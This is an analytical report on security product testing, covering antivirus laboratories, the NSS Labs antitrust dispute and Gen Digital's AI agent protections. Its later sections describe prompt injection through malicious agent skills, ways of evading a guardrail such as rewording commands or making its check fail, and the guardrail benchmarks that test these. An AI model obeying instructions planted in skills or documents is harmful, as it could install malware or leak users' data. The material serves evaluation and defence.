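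AV-Comparatives keeps failures private so that vendors can use its detailed feedback to improve "without public exposure". In 2027 it will offer vendors that failed a private test with the same attacks as in 2026, before the next public round in 2028. Keeping failures private probably also brings in vendors that would otherwise refuse to be tested. Morgenstern of AV-TEST complained that some vendors avoid testing, and a vendor that fails in private and fixes its product does more for its customers than one that never enters. But AV-Comparatives could keep the names private and still publish how many products entered and how many failed, so that buyers could see how hard the certificate is to get.

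SE Labs' rule for single-product reports has a similar effect, because vendors can keep bad results private. Suppose a product stops 95% of attacks and its vendor pays for five separate tests of 100 attacks each. There is a 47% chance that at least one report will show 98% or more, and the vendor can publish that one and withhold the rest. SE Labs refuses to publish comparisons sponsored by one vendor for almost the same reason, saying that readers might wonder how many unpublished tests came before the "right" result. Yet it suggests that readers build their own comparisons from its single-product reports, where the same question arises.

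### Scores and real computers

Test computers have no owners to ignore warnings or turn off protection. AV-Comparatives marks a result as "user-dependent" when it depends on the user's decision, but it cannot measure what millions of people would decide.

Studies of antivirus on people's own machines are rare. One of the best known, *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque et al., 2013), monitored the laptops of 50 people for four months. All the laptops ran the same regularly updated antivirus. Malware reached 38% of them and infected 20%. With so few people, the true infection rate for such users could have been between 10% and 34%. Windows and antivirus software have also changed a great deal since then.

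The study's 20% is a share of computers, while laboratories report a share of attacks, so it does not mean that the antivirus stopped only 80% of attacks. If a product stops 99% of attacks and each user meets 20 of them, at least one attack will get through for 18% of users. So a household can get infected even when its product earned an excellent score honestly.

The scores are most useful to buyers for ruling products out. A product that does clearly worse than its rivals in several consecutive tests, at more than one laboratory, is very probably worse, as Defender was from 2013 to 2015. The differences among the remaining products are usually too small to matter. AV-Comparatives' *FAQ* advises readers to look beyond protection scores, since most tested products do well, and to consider price, speed, false alarms and ease of use. Buyers can judge most of these during a free trial.

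## The NSS Labs lawsuits over who controls security tests

NSS Labs, a testing company in Austin, Texas, rated security products for business buyers, who, unlike households, had security staff. Between 2017 and 2019 it fought in court with CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, the standards body to which they all belonged, over whether a laboratory may test a product without its vendor's cooperation. These buyers still needed NSS and depended on who paid for its tests, which counts against the main objection to the antivirus comparison, that expert buyers can look after themselves.

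NSS sold private tests to individual vendors and kept the results confidential. It also ran group tests of competing products at no charge to vendors. According to NSS Labs (2019), it rated each product "Recommended", "Neutral" or "Caution". It then sold the report to companies considering a purchase and to vendors. Its founder, Bob Walder, said in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020) that the group tests were "on our dime", and a former employee said most of the revenue came from vendors.

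Laboratories struggle to get even expert buyers to pay for such tests. Suppose a group test costs $400,000 and 1,000 companies would each gain $2,000 from reading the results. The test would be worth five times its cost, and the laboratory would break even if 200 of the companies bought the report for $2,000. But companies can often learn the results for free from the press or the winners' advertisements, so few have a reason to pay. A vendor, however, may earn back the price of a private test with one extra contract.

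### The Falcon report

CrowdStrike hired NSS in 2016 to run private tests of Falcon, its program for protecting company computers. CrowdStrike ended the deal because of the quality of the tests, which had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then bought Falcon through a reseller and included it in a group test, although CrowdStrike asked it to stop.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued to block the report, claiming NSS had obtained the software illegally. A federal judge refused, and NSS published the report with a "caution" rating for Falcon, according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*.

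In May 2019 NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled on confidential terms, and NSS retracted its test result and apologised. NSS said its testing "was incomplete and the product was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", as quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

NSS made this admission as part of a settlement, so the cost of continuing the lawsuit may have partly motivated it. But the error it describes is specific and plausible. If the admission is accurate, companies had spent more than two years reading a poor rating of a product that NSS had not set up properly. If NSS made it only to end the lawsuit, companies lost an accurate result. Their security staff could not tell which had happened because they had not seen the settings NSS used.

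Qihoo's special configuration for testers shows why a laboratory might prefer to buy a product without the vendor's help. But business products need more setup than consumer ones, and a laboratory working alone can get it wrong. A laboratory could avoid both problems by buying the product anonymously, then showing the vendor the settings and logs before publishing.

### AMTSO's standard

AMTSO had 51 members in September 2018, including NSS and most of the large antivirus vendors, according to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*. Today it has more than 60. In May 2018 the members adopted the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*, which covers how laboratories and vendors should deal with each other. Of the 18 people in the working group that developed it, ten came from nine vendors, including CrowdStrike and Symantec. Four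 came from three laboratories: AV-Comparatives, SE Labs and NSS. The other four came from AMTSO and AppEsteem, a software certification company whose chief executive, Dennis Batchelder, was AMTSO's president.

AMTSO confirms that a public test complies if the laboratory follows rules such as these:

- It notifies every vendor it may include between two months and five business days before the test starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days.
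- It gives vendors a test plan, either directly or on AMTSO's website.
- It lets vendors comment on the plan and the results, and AMTSO posts the comments.

Vendors that take part can review the evidence about their own product and dispute the findings. If a vendor declines, the laboratory can still test its product, which the standard calls an "included product". The standard itself therefore gives vendors no veto. It also doesn't prescribe particular attacks, and AMTSO does not vouch for the accuracy of the results.

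NSS objected mainly to the advance notice, which it said let vendors tailor their products to the test. How much this matters depends on the test. AV-Comparatives often attacks products with malicious web addresses it found only minutes earlier, so vendors can't learn from the plan which addresses it will use. But if a plan names the hacking group the laboratory will imitate, vendors can spend two months preparing for that group's methods.

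Vendors argued that tests without such rules were unfair and often wrong. ESET said NSS had not publicly corrected all the errors in its 2017 results, despite agreeing to do so. In spring 2018 AMTSO had a team review a test of business products that had not followed its draft standard. The team concluded that the laboratory, which AMTSO did not name, had put some products at a significant disadvantage by failing to notify every vendor properly. The laboratory had also not made clear which vendors had been able to dispute their results, and its chart showed a red arrow for a vendor it had never tested.

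The first two faults could change a product's rating, and the third could mislead a reader who only looked at the chart. AMTSO was reviewing the test to show the value of its own standard, but these are concrete faults that giving vendors notice and a chance to reply would help prevent. Those steps could also have helped prevent the Falcon error, if CrowdStrike had been willing to look at the settings.

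### Licences that forbid testing

NSS also complained about vendors' licence terms for security software, which it said prohibited comparative testing and barred customers from lending their copies for it. Vikram Phatak, then its chief executive, said the vendors had made testing subject to their permission, according to CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*.

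Such licence terms let vendors block tests, which the standard does not. A laboratory that buys a copy and tests it breaks the licence, as does a customer that lends its copy to a laboratory for testing. If vendors give permission only to laboratories that follow AMTSO's standard, the voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice.

CrowdStrike said that NSS "obtains products through fraudulent means". A vendor has a legitimate interest in stopping a careless laboratory from publishing a false result, but a blanket ban on comparative testing also stops careful laboratories. A vendor that objects to a particular report can sue over it, as CrowdStrike did.

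These clauses weaken one of the advantages of expert buyers. A term against comparative testing might prohibit a company from trying two guardrails side by side, or at least from sharing the results with other buyers. If a guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could also close the tester's account. A company planning a comparative trial should check the licence first and ask the vendor to remove any clause that prohibits it.

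### The boycott claim

On 18 September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under federal and Californian antitrust law. It alleged that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer had organised a meeting of vendors in San Francisco in February 2017, the month of the Falcon report. NSS said the vendors had agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would not deal with laboratories that ignored it.

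The most specific evidence was an email that Mark Kennedy of Symantec allegedly sent to AMTSO's members on 19 May 2018, three days before the standard took effect. Kennedy wrote that Symantec would not deal with a testing company that did not follow the standard. According to NSS, other vendors announced the same policy at an AMTSO meeting two days later, and the agenda for a June meeting included "Driving Adoption: Companies Requiring AMTSO Standards".

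A single vendor is normally free to hire any laboratory it likes, so Symantec's email would have been unremarkable on its own. Because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, NSS needed to show that the vendors had acted together.

The defendants who commented denied the claims. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization" and pointed out that AV-Comparatives, SE Labs and the American non-profit MITRE had all tested its products. AMTSO noted that an NSS employee had helped to write the standard. NSS had argued in its complaint that laboratories were a small minority in AMTSO and that vendors had easily outvoted them on the standard.

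### The Justice Department steps in

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. NSS made both kinds of claim, but the per se claim would have been much easier to prove.

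AMTSO replied that a 2004 law shielded it from per se antitrust claims. The law covers standards organisations whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. In June 2019 the US Department of Justice's antitrust division filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), which urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified.

The department focused on balance. Congress wanted standards work "not dominated by any single group of interested persons", and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department argued that the other safeguards do little good without balance, because a dominant group can satisfy a voting rule by itself. For example, if an organisation has 40 vendors and ten laboratories and passes rules with 70% of the votes, 35 vendors can pass one even if every laboratory objects. The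 department also said AMTSO should have to prove that it qualified, since it knew its own procedures best, but did not argue that a boycott had taken place.

AMTSO's lawyers, in Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, warned that this reading would make the law nearly useless, because standards bodies would have to go to trial to prove that it covered them. A trial would be a real burden for the many such bodies with small budgets and volunteer directors. But the balance requirement means nothing if a body can claim protection simply by asserting that it is balanced. Because vendors outnumber laboratories in the market, AMTSO could hardly have achieved balance by giving each member an equal vote. It could do so by giving laboratories a separate say, which it now does to some extent. AMTSO's *Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization Policy Regarding Classes of Member*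 (2023) divides organisations into testers and non-testers to balance their interests in voting.

### The dismissal

On 13 August 2019 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint but let NSS try again. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*:

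| What NSS had to allege | Why the judge found it lacking |
|---|---|
| ESET joined the boycott | NSS did not place ESET at the 2017 meeting, and ESET had voted against the standard |
| AMTSO joined the boycott | AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard by vote, and it does not hire laboratories |
| The boycott was illegal per se | The standard gave a plausible reason why it would improve testing |
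| The vendors had market power | Symantec and ESET might be 1% or 100% of NSS's potential vendor customers |
| Competition suffered, not just NSS | NSS had not linked its lost revenue to wider harm, and it still tested without giving notice |

NSS's lawyer told the judge that ESET had voted no because it wanted an even stricter standard, but NSS had not put this in its complaint. Symantec did not dispute, for the purposes of its motion, that a conspiracy existed. The judge did not decide whether AMTSO qualified for protection under the 2004 law, but she thought there might be factual questions about it.

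The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether vendors boycotted NSS, but it shows how hard such a claim is for a laboratory to prove. The laboratory must define the market and measure the vendors' power in it, as well as produce the emails. The judge had a good point about the standard, which NSS was free to ignore and did. Her reasoning about the licences is less reassuring. She faulted NSS for not alleging that the defendants' terms actually shut it out, and never had to consider whether such terms would be lawful.

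NSS filed an amended complaint in October, and the defendants moved to dismiss that too. NSS dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its reply was due, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), which represented Symantec. NSS said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure". AMTSO called the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", and in April 2020 a judge refused its request for legal fees (Docket Navigator's *Antitrust Report*, 2020).

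### Closure and return

By then NSS had softened its own reports. In its 2019 group test of business products, it hid the names of vendors with low scores. Its new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, called this a "promote, not demote" approach, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. A company reading the report could find a good product but could not check whether the one it already used had scored poorly. NSS had gone to court over independent testing, but it was now protecting vendors from its own bad results because it needed their business, not because it lacked their permission.

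In October 2019 Consecutive, a private equity firm, bought NSS without announcing the deal. On 15 October 2020 Brvenik told employees that the company was closing that day. On its website, NSS blamed the pandemic, but former employees told SearchSecurity (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020) that the company had been running out of cash before the sale. Some of them thought the antitrust suit had been an expensive mistake. One former employee told Dark Reading that vendors had come to see NSS's tests as unreliable and not transparent enough.

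NSS's closure had other causes. The company had taken venture capital to build a security monitoring platform for companies, which sold poorly. Phatak, who had left in 2018 after a heart attack, called that decision a mistake. So the closure isn't clear evidence that vendors can shut down a laboratory they dislike by withholding their business, although losing that business would have hurt a company that depended on it.

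Phatak later bought back some of the assets and relaunched NSS on 9 July 2025, with its senior partners and executives as the only owners, according to NSS Labs (2025). NSS sells confidential tests to vendors, companies and service providers. Public reports come from CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that Phatak founded with two of the same executives. CyberRatings.org is funded by memberships, report sales and corporate donations, according to *NSS Labs Is Back! And That's a Great Thing* (Raynovich, 2025).

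Selling more tests to the companies that use the products would reduce NSS's dependence on vendors. But a confidential test helps only the company that pays for it, so most buyers will still rely on public reports. The dispute may also recur in AI security, since AMTSO has issued guidelines for testing agent products and NSS is developing tests of AI guardrails.

### Vendors leave MITRE

When NSS closed, many in the industry hoped MITRE would fill the gap. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques hackers use, and its evaluations imitate the methods of a known hacking group. It publishes the results for free, and vendors decide whether to take part.

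The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluation of business products fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced that they would skip the 2025 round. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggested that some vendors had put their own product work first. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said the organisation made the test harder each year to push the industry forward, and conceded that it may have gone too far in 2025.

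Both explanations may be true, but a buyer can't tell a vendor that was too busy from one that expected a bad score. Microsoft was among the vendors in SE Labs' test of enterprise products in early 2026, so it did not avoid testing altogether.

Clancy also said that vendors could upgrade their products to prepare for the test. MITRE considers this a benefit because customers get the improvements too, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection and protection in the 2025 round (TechIntelPro's *CrowdStrike Scores 100% Detection, Protection in MITRE Test* (2025)), and part of that score may come from preparing for attackers it knew would be in the test.

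### SE Labs' PIVOT

On 15 September 2026 SE Labs launched a public round of PIVOT, a test in which its staff imitate hacking groups from the first break-in to the theft of data. CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Broadcom, which now owns Symantec's business products, have joined. All five had taken part in MITRE's evaluations, and CrowdStrike still did in 2025, so they did not all switch from MITRE's tests to PIVOT.

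Vendors gave reasons that suited SE Labs' sales pitch. Broadcom's Adam Bromwich praised its transparency and the access it gives analysts. Simon Reed of Sophos said it would show which products really prevent attacks and which vendors were "just tuning for test conditions", and neither he nor Bromwich mentioned MITRE.

SE Labs sets the rules for its tests and publishes its method in advance. It tells vendors when a test starts and ends, but not when the attacks will come. It asks vendors to submit the settings that typical customers use and forbids artificial ones. Before SE Labs publishes the results, analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence, and vendors learn where their products fell short.

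These rules borrow from both sides of the NSS dispute. Vendors know the method and can catch mistakes like the one NSS admitted over Falcon, while surprise attacks make it harder for them to prepare for a particular day. The weak point is that vendors supply the settings. SE Labs could compare these with the settings used by real customers, some of whom pay it to assess the products they use.

Vendors also helped shape the test. SE Labs first ran a private pilot with Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro, and used their feedback to refine the public round. Participation was initially by invitation only.

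SE Labs did not say in its announcements who pays for PIVOT. It funds its other comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors, and it tells them that its reports support "credible marketing" (SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*). A lab with that income can still report bad scores, as SE Labs did for Webroot. But vendors could leave PIVOT as they left MITRE, and SE Labs has more to lose than MITRE because some of them are its customers.

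SE Labs plans to publish the full results for all vendors in January 2027. Cisco and Trend Micro were in the pilot but are not among the five vendors SE Labs has named for the public round. They may have dropped out for ordinary reasons, and a pilot is a sensible way to find faults in a new test. But the pilot also let vendors see their results privately, so any that did badly could stay out of the public round.

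## Gen Digital, owner of Norton and Avast, enters AI agent security

Gen Digital now offers protection for AI agents to the same households that use its antivirus, so the objection that buyers are experts does not apply to its customers.

Symantec, which owned Norton, bought LifeLock in 2017, renamed itself NortonLifeLock, and bought Avira in 2021. In September 2022 it merged with Avast, which had owned AVG since 2016, to form Gen Digital. By April 2026 the company had about 500 million users, about 79 million of them paying customers, according to Gen Digital's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

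### Six launches in eight months

Gen's first agent products were a response to OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that became popular in late January 2026. OpenClaw can run commands, read and write files, and manage email and calendars. Users add skills to it from ClawHub, a public registry.

| Launched in 2026 | Product | What it inspects | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Agent Trust Hub, with a skill scanner | A skill's instructions, before installation | A verdict on the skill |
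| 17 February | Ratings on Skills.sh | Skills listed in that directory | One of four risk levels |
| 19 February | Sage | An agent's commands, downloads and file changes | Allow, ask or deny |
| 9 April | Norton AI Agent Protection | The same, using Sage | The same, inside Norton 360 |
| 30 April | VPN for Agents | Nothing, since it only reroutes traffic | A private connection for the agent |
| 25 September | AI Data Checker | How AI apps and agents use data | Information about what happens to that data |

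Users enter the web address of an OpenClaw skill into the scanner. Gen Digital also suggests telling the agent to check every skill there before installing it (*Gen Launches Agent Trust Hub for Safer Agentic Era*, 2026). This is convenient, but it relies on the agent to keep following that instruction, and prompt injection works by making agents abandon their instructions.

The Skills.sh ratings came from a partnership with Vercel, which runs a platform for building and hosting websites. Gen rates each skill as Safe, Low Risk, High Risk or Critical Risk, and Gen Digital's *Gen and Vercel Partner to Bring Independent Safety Verification* (2026) calls this "independent" verification. Gen is independent of the skills' authors, but thirteen days earlier it had opened its own marketplace of vetted skills as an alternative to the "wild west" of public repositories, so it benefits if skills elsewhere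 look dangerous. Skills.sh limits this conflict by also showing ratings from two other security companies, Snyk and Socket.

### How Sage decides

Sage checks an agent's actions just before they happen. When the agent tries to run a command, open a web address, write a file or install a software package, Sage compares the action with a list of dangerous patterns, such as a command that deletes the user's home folder. It checks Gen's servers to see whether a web address is known to host malware or a fake login page. It also looks up packages and flags suspicious ones, such as a package published two hours ago under a name one letter away from a popular one. Sage then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses it and asks the user.

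Checking actions has an advantage over reading text because an attacker can word a hidden instruction in many ways. An agent tricked into wiping a disk still has to issue a command that does so, and Sage can recognise that command. Checking actions helps less against theft through ordinary tools, since an agent that forwards private emails through a mail program the user has approved runs no destructive command and visits no malicious site.

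The verdict that leaves the decision to the user has a different weakness. Many Norton customers can't tell whether a paused command is harmless, though a programmer probably could, and people who see many of these questions tend to approve the commands out of habit.

Sage also lets an action through if its own check fails, according to Gen Digital's product page, *Sage*. Gen reasons that security should never interrupt the user's work. That is defensible for a free tool that people could easily remove, but an attacker who could make the check fail would get past it.

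By October, Norton had renamed its version Safe AI and added support for Mac computers and a fourth agent tool, Visual Studio Code. On Windows, its Safe Zone setting also limits which files an agent can use. Safe Zone may be the most valuable part for a household because anyone can test it by asking the agent to open a forbidden file.

### The 18,000 exposed agents

Gen launched the Agent Trust Hub with a warning that more than 18,000 OpenClaw instances were "open for attack". An instance is a running copy of the program, and it is exposed if strangers can reach it over the internet. Gen did not explain how it counted them.

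Other researchers reported higher counts than Gen. Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, counted over 21,000 on 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) put the number above 30,000 on 19 February. So Gen's number was, if anything, too low, whereas John McAfee's estimate for the Michelangelo virus was too high.

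"Open for attack" is a stronger claim than "exposed", because an instance that strangers can reach may still require a password. But Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, reported that criminals began exploiting OpenClaw within 72 hours of its wide adoption, partly through a serious flaw in the program.

The products Gen was promoting did not address the danger it warned about. The scanner and the marketplace both check skills, but someone whose OpenClaw is reachable from the internet needs to change its network settings. The danger also affected a small minority. Gen wrote that millions of agents were in consumers' hands, and 18,000 is less than 1% of even two million.

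Gen Digital also reports on its news page that it blocks a threat linked to an AI chatbot every 30 seconds on average. This sounds worse than it is, because it comes to 2,880 a day among about 500 million users, or one per user every 475 years. If only one user in ten has the relevant protection and uses chatbots, it is still one per such user every 48 years.

### Malicious skills

In the same February announcement, Gen said that nearly 15% of the skills it had seen contained malicious instructions. Fifteen days later, Gen Digital's *Introducing Sage* (2026) reported around 400 malicious skills on ClawHub, or 12% of those available when Gen found them, which implies a total of about 3,300. Gen did not explain the difference. It may have looked beyond ClawHub the first time or refined its count.

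Other security companies reported similar shares. Bitdefender found malicious code or instructions in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh and found critical flaws, such as malware or prompt injection, in 13.4%. These companies all sell security, so they share an interest in high numbers. But other researchers could check Gen's claim, because Norton says specifically that the 400 skills told agents to download malware.

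But the 12% share soon went out of date. ClawHub had 18,412 skills by 9 March, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of 238,180 skills. The original 400 would be about 2% of that, though attackers may have added more, so the true share could have been higher. Norton still repeats the 12% on its web page for the product it launched in April, without saying that the count dates from February.

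### Does the scanner return clean results?

Holzbauer and colleagues also collected scanners' verdicts on skills from Skills.sh. Gen's scanner passed 53,611 skills and failed 8,552, or 13.8%. Office Depot's program, by contrast, never gave a clean result to a customer who reported a problem. But Gen's scanner failed a larger share of the skills it checked than Snyk's (7.7%) or Socket's (3.8%).

The scanners disagree about which skills to flag. The study ran five scanners, including Gen's, one from Cisco and one that the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3, on the same 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and just 33 by all five. These figures do not show which scanner is best, because nobody has a reliable list of which skills are malicious.

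The researchers then took 2,887 skills that both the Cisco and GPT-based scanners had rated as dangerous and compared each with the software project it belonged to. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This suggests that many warnings about skills are false, but it does not refute Gen's February count, because the test did not use Gen's verdicts and left out ClawHub. The researchers also concede that a skilled attacker could build a project that looks innocent.

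If 1% of the skills on Skills.sh were malicious and Gen's scanner caught them all, only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. If 10% were malicious, up to 73% of its warnings would be correct.

Some of these warnings may be fair even when the skill's author is honest. Gen defines High Risk as "significant security concerns", which could describe a useful skill that needs broad access to the user's files. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of disagreements between that registry's detectors, argues that a risky skill can be legitimate if its author documents and signs it properly. A developer can read the documentation and decide whether to use the skill, but a household will probably see only the words "High Risk".

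Gen also has less reason to cheat than Office Depot had. Its scanner is free, and users can avoid a bad skill at no cost by not installing it. Gen can profit only indirectly, if worried users go on to buy Norton.

### What comes with a subscription

Norton included agent protection for all Norton 360 customers at no extra charge during the beta, but it warned that "Plan eligibility may change after the beta period", so customers who come to rely on it might have to move to a more expensive plan to keep it. Gen's basic agent protection doesn't require a subscription, because Avast offers the same kind of protection, also based on Sage, in both the free and paid versions of Avast One, and anyone can install Sage itself for free.

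Gen has also handled consent better than it did with its cryptocurrency miner, Norton Crypto. Safe AI checks an agent's actions only if the customer adds that feature to the agent, and the customer can remove it later.

Gen's message to investors is more commercial. Its annual report describes building agent protection, including the VPN, into its "core memberships". According to Barchart's *Gen Digital Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, chief executive Vincent Pilette told investors in May 2026 that products built on other companies' AI models would have lower profit margins because Gen pays for each use, and that Gen intended to make money from them through membership.

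A small effect on renewals would make that worthwhile. If 86% of customers renewed each year instead of 85%, the average customer would stay for 7.1 years instead of 6.7 and bring in about 7% more revenue. An agent feature could raise renewals this much whether or not it stopped any attacks, because customers would be responding to the promise of protection.

Gen also uses the product to advertise others. On the help page for Safe AI, Norton asks, "Is your computer slow?" and offers Norton Utilities Ultimate. Norton Utilities was one of the programs in the 2012 lawsuit over Symantec's free scans. An advertisement is much milder than a false diagnosis, but many readers come to that page because they are worried about security.

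Gen's customers have few alternatives. Norton claims to be the first consumer security brand to protect people using agents, and most of the 102 products in the Agent Security Index are for companies. Agent makers are adding their own protection, though, and Gen warns investors that platforms with free security could reduce demand for its products. Gen has proposed an open standard, AARTS, for how agent platforms report security events to outside products. The standard would make it easier for customers to switch security products, and would help keep platforms from shutting Gen out, as Kaspersky said Microsoft had done to it.

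### What leaves the computer

Norton tells customers of Safe AI: "Your prompts, files, and activity stay private and on your device." Further down the same page, it lists what the product sends out:

- the web addresses the agent visits, to Norton's reputation service
- hashes of packages, which are short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents
- package names, to the public libraries that host them
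- a fingerprint of each plugin or tool the agent uses
- the product's version, the operating system and the type of agent, at the start of each session

The web addresses an agent visits are part of its activity, so Norton's first statement is wrong. Gen says on Sage's web page that "only URLs and package hashes" go to its reputation services, which is more accurate. Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer* reports that Sage sends hashes of web addresses and that users can turn off both reputation services. A hash would reveal less than the address, but Norton and Avast both say they send the addresses.

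Avast collected the same kind of data, web addresses, and passed it to Jumpshot. Web addresses can reveal just as much about a user when an agent opens them. Neither Norton's nor Avast's help page gives a limit on how long the company keeps the addresses or explains whether it links them to a customer's account.

The FTC's 2024 order against selling Avast users' browsing data for advertising should prevent the most obvious repeat of the Jumpshot sales, since Avast One is an Avast product. The order predates Gen's agent products, so a regulator might have to decide whether pages an agent opens count as the user's browsing. It is less clear how far the order covers products sold under the Norton name.

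Gen can profit from data without selling it. It tells investors that its telemetry "across devices, identities, and financial signals" feeds a cycle in which more data leads to better detection, more trust and more growth. It also uses what it knows about customers' identities and behaviour to recommend loans, insurance and other products from more than 600 outside companies. Having this marketplace gives Gen less need to sell user data, as Avast did through Jumpshot. Gen does not say that it uses data from agents for its recommendations, and it describes the data behind them as "user-permissioned".

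Sage's design is the best evidence in Gen's favour. Commands, source code and the contents of files stay on the user's computer, whereas many guardrails send the full text to a vendor's servers. Because Sage is open source, outside programmers can check what it sends. Avast's users had no way to check its promises about anonymous data. Reading Sage's code does not reveal what the rest of the Norton program does, or what Gen does with the addresses on its servers.

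VPN for Agents raises the question more sharply, because all of an agent's traffic passes through Gen's network. Gen Digital's *Gen Accelerates Agentic Security and Privacy for the AI Era* (2026) promises less tracking by others but gives no terms for what Gen itself records. The service was available to a limited number of customers at the time. Gen's own products would be a useful first test for AI Data Checker, which the company launched five months later and which promises to help people understand what AI apps and agents do with their data (Gen Digital, *AI Apps and Agents Are Taking Off*, 2026).

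### Awards for a different product

Norton displays a 2025 AV-Comparatives award and a 2026 AV-TEST award at the top of its web page for AI Agent Protection. The first award predates the product, and AV-TEST's consumer awards are for antivirus. Gen Digital's *Norton Launches AI Agent Protection in Norton 360* (2026) also ends with a statement that independent laboratories certify Norton's products. The awards and certifications apply to Norton's antivirus, but a customer could easily take them as evidence about the agent feature.

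Norton says that feature has more than 300 detection rules but gives no detection rate. Schneier complained that early security reviews counted signatures in the same way. Gen publishes the rules, so a programmer could judge whether they cover a particular attack. Attackers can also read them and reword a command until no rule matches.

Gen's web page for Sage shows it blocking the download of a standard harmless test file that antivirus companies use to check that a scanner is running. Customers can repeat this test, but it shows only that Sage is switched on. Gen has written that AI protection needs standard benchmarks, and its staff are helping to develop them.

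## Advertised and measured detection rates for prompt-injection guardrails

Unlike Norton, vendors that sell guardrails to companies often advertise a detection rate. These rates are close to 100% and usually come from tests that the vendor ran or paid for.

On its product page for *Falcon Guardian*, which monitors AI agents on company computers, CrowdStrike advertises 99% detection of prompt attacks. It attributes the figure in a footnote to "internal benchmark testing" and gives neither the number of attacks nor a false positive rate. Techzine, a trade publication, reports a detection rate above 98% for Lakera's platform, with less than 0.5% false positives. Check Point, which now owns Lakera, tells customers in its *AI Agent Security Evaluation* that a false positive rate below 0.5% is typical "at production scale, with calibration". GuardionAI runs a public leaderboard, *Comprehensive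 benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, on which its own product ranks first. Four of the eight products listed, including Lakera's, have no scores.

Check Point's advice to companies running their own trials is mostly sound. It warns against using small or hand-picked sets of examples, and against testing only attacks, which would hide false positives. But Check Point also says that it usually helps customers run these trials, so that "new coverage lands during the evaluation window". If a vendor improves its product during a trial, the customer may end up measuring how well the vendor has learned the trial's attacks. The customer can prevent this by withholding some attacks until the end.

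### How a guardrail gets its score

A typical guardrail gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles an attack, and blocks anything above a threshold. To test it, a laboratory or vendor runs known attacks and harmless texts through it and counts how many of each it blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless texts, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

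Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen open guardrails. At its normal setting, one of them, PIGuard, caught about three quarters of the injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents. It also flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs, including "Password updated.", which it scored as a certain attack. When Liu set the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

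On another test set, BIPIA, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks at the same false positive rate, the best result of the fifteen. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, but not on the attacks that Liu used in testing. Training on one half of a data set and testing on the other is standard practice, unlike Qihoo's special configuration for antivirus testers. The result could still mislead buyers. In 2025 Mozilla.ai had concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

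Some guardrails did much better than PIGuard on agents' data. A model from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a second set of agent tasks, with almost no false alarms. Liu found no overlap between its training data and either set. Liu did not test closed commercial services, which may also do better.

The Horizon-Labs model did less well on contracts. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) compares eleven guardrails on legal documents containing instructions planted for an AI reviewer. Some guardrails flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing, and none was better on every measure than a simple list of suspicious word patterns. The Horizon-Labs model scored highest, but mainly by detecting edits to the contract, whether or not they were hostile.

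A company therefore can't assume that a guardrail's score on emails will hold for invoices or contracts. It can't easily compare published scores either. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviews six published defences. Only three have a usable false positive rate, and those rates were measured under different conditions. Common scoring rules would help, and AMTSO has begun to write some.

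### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

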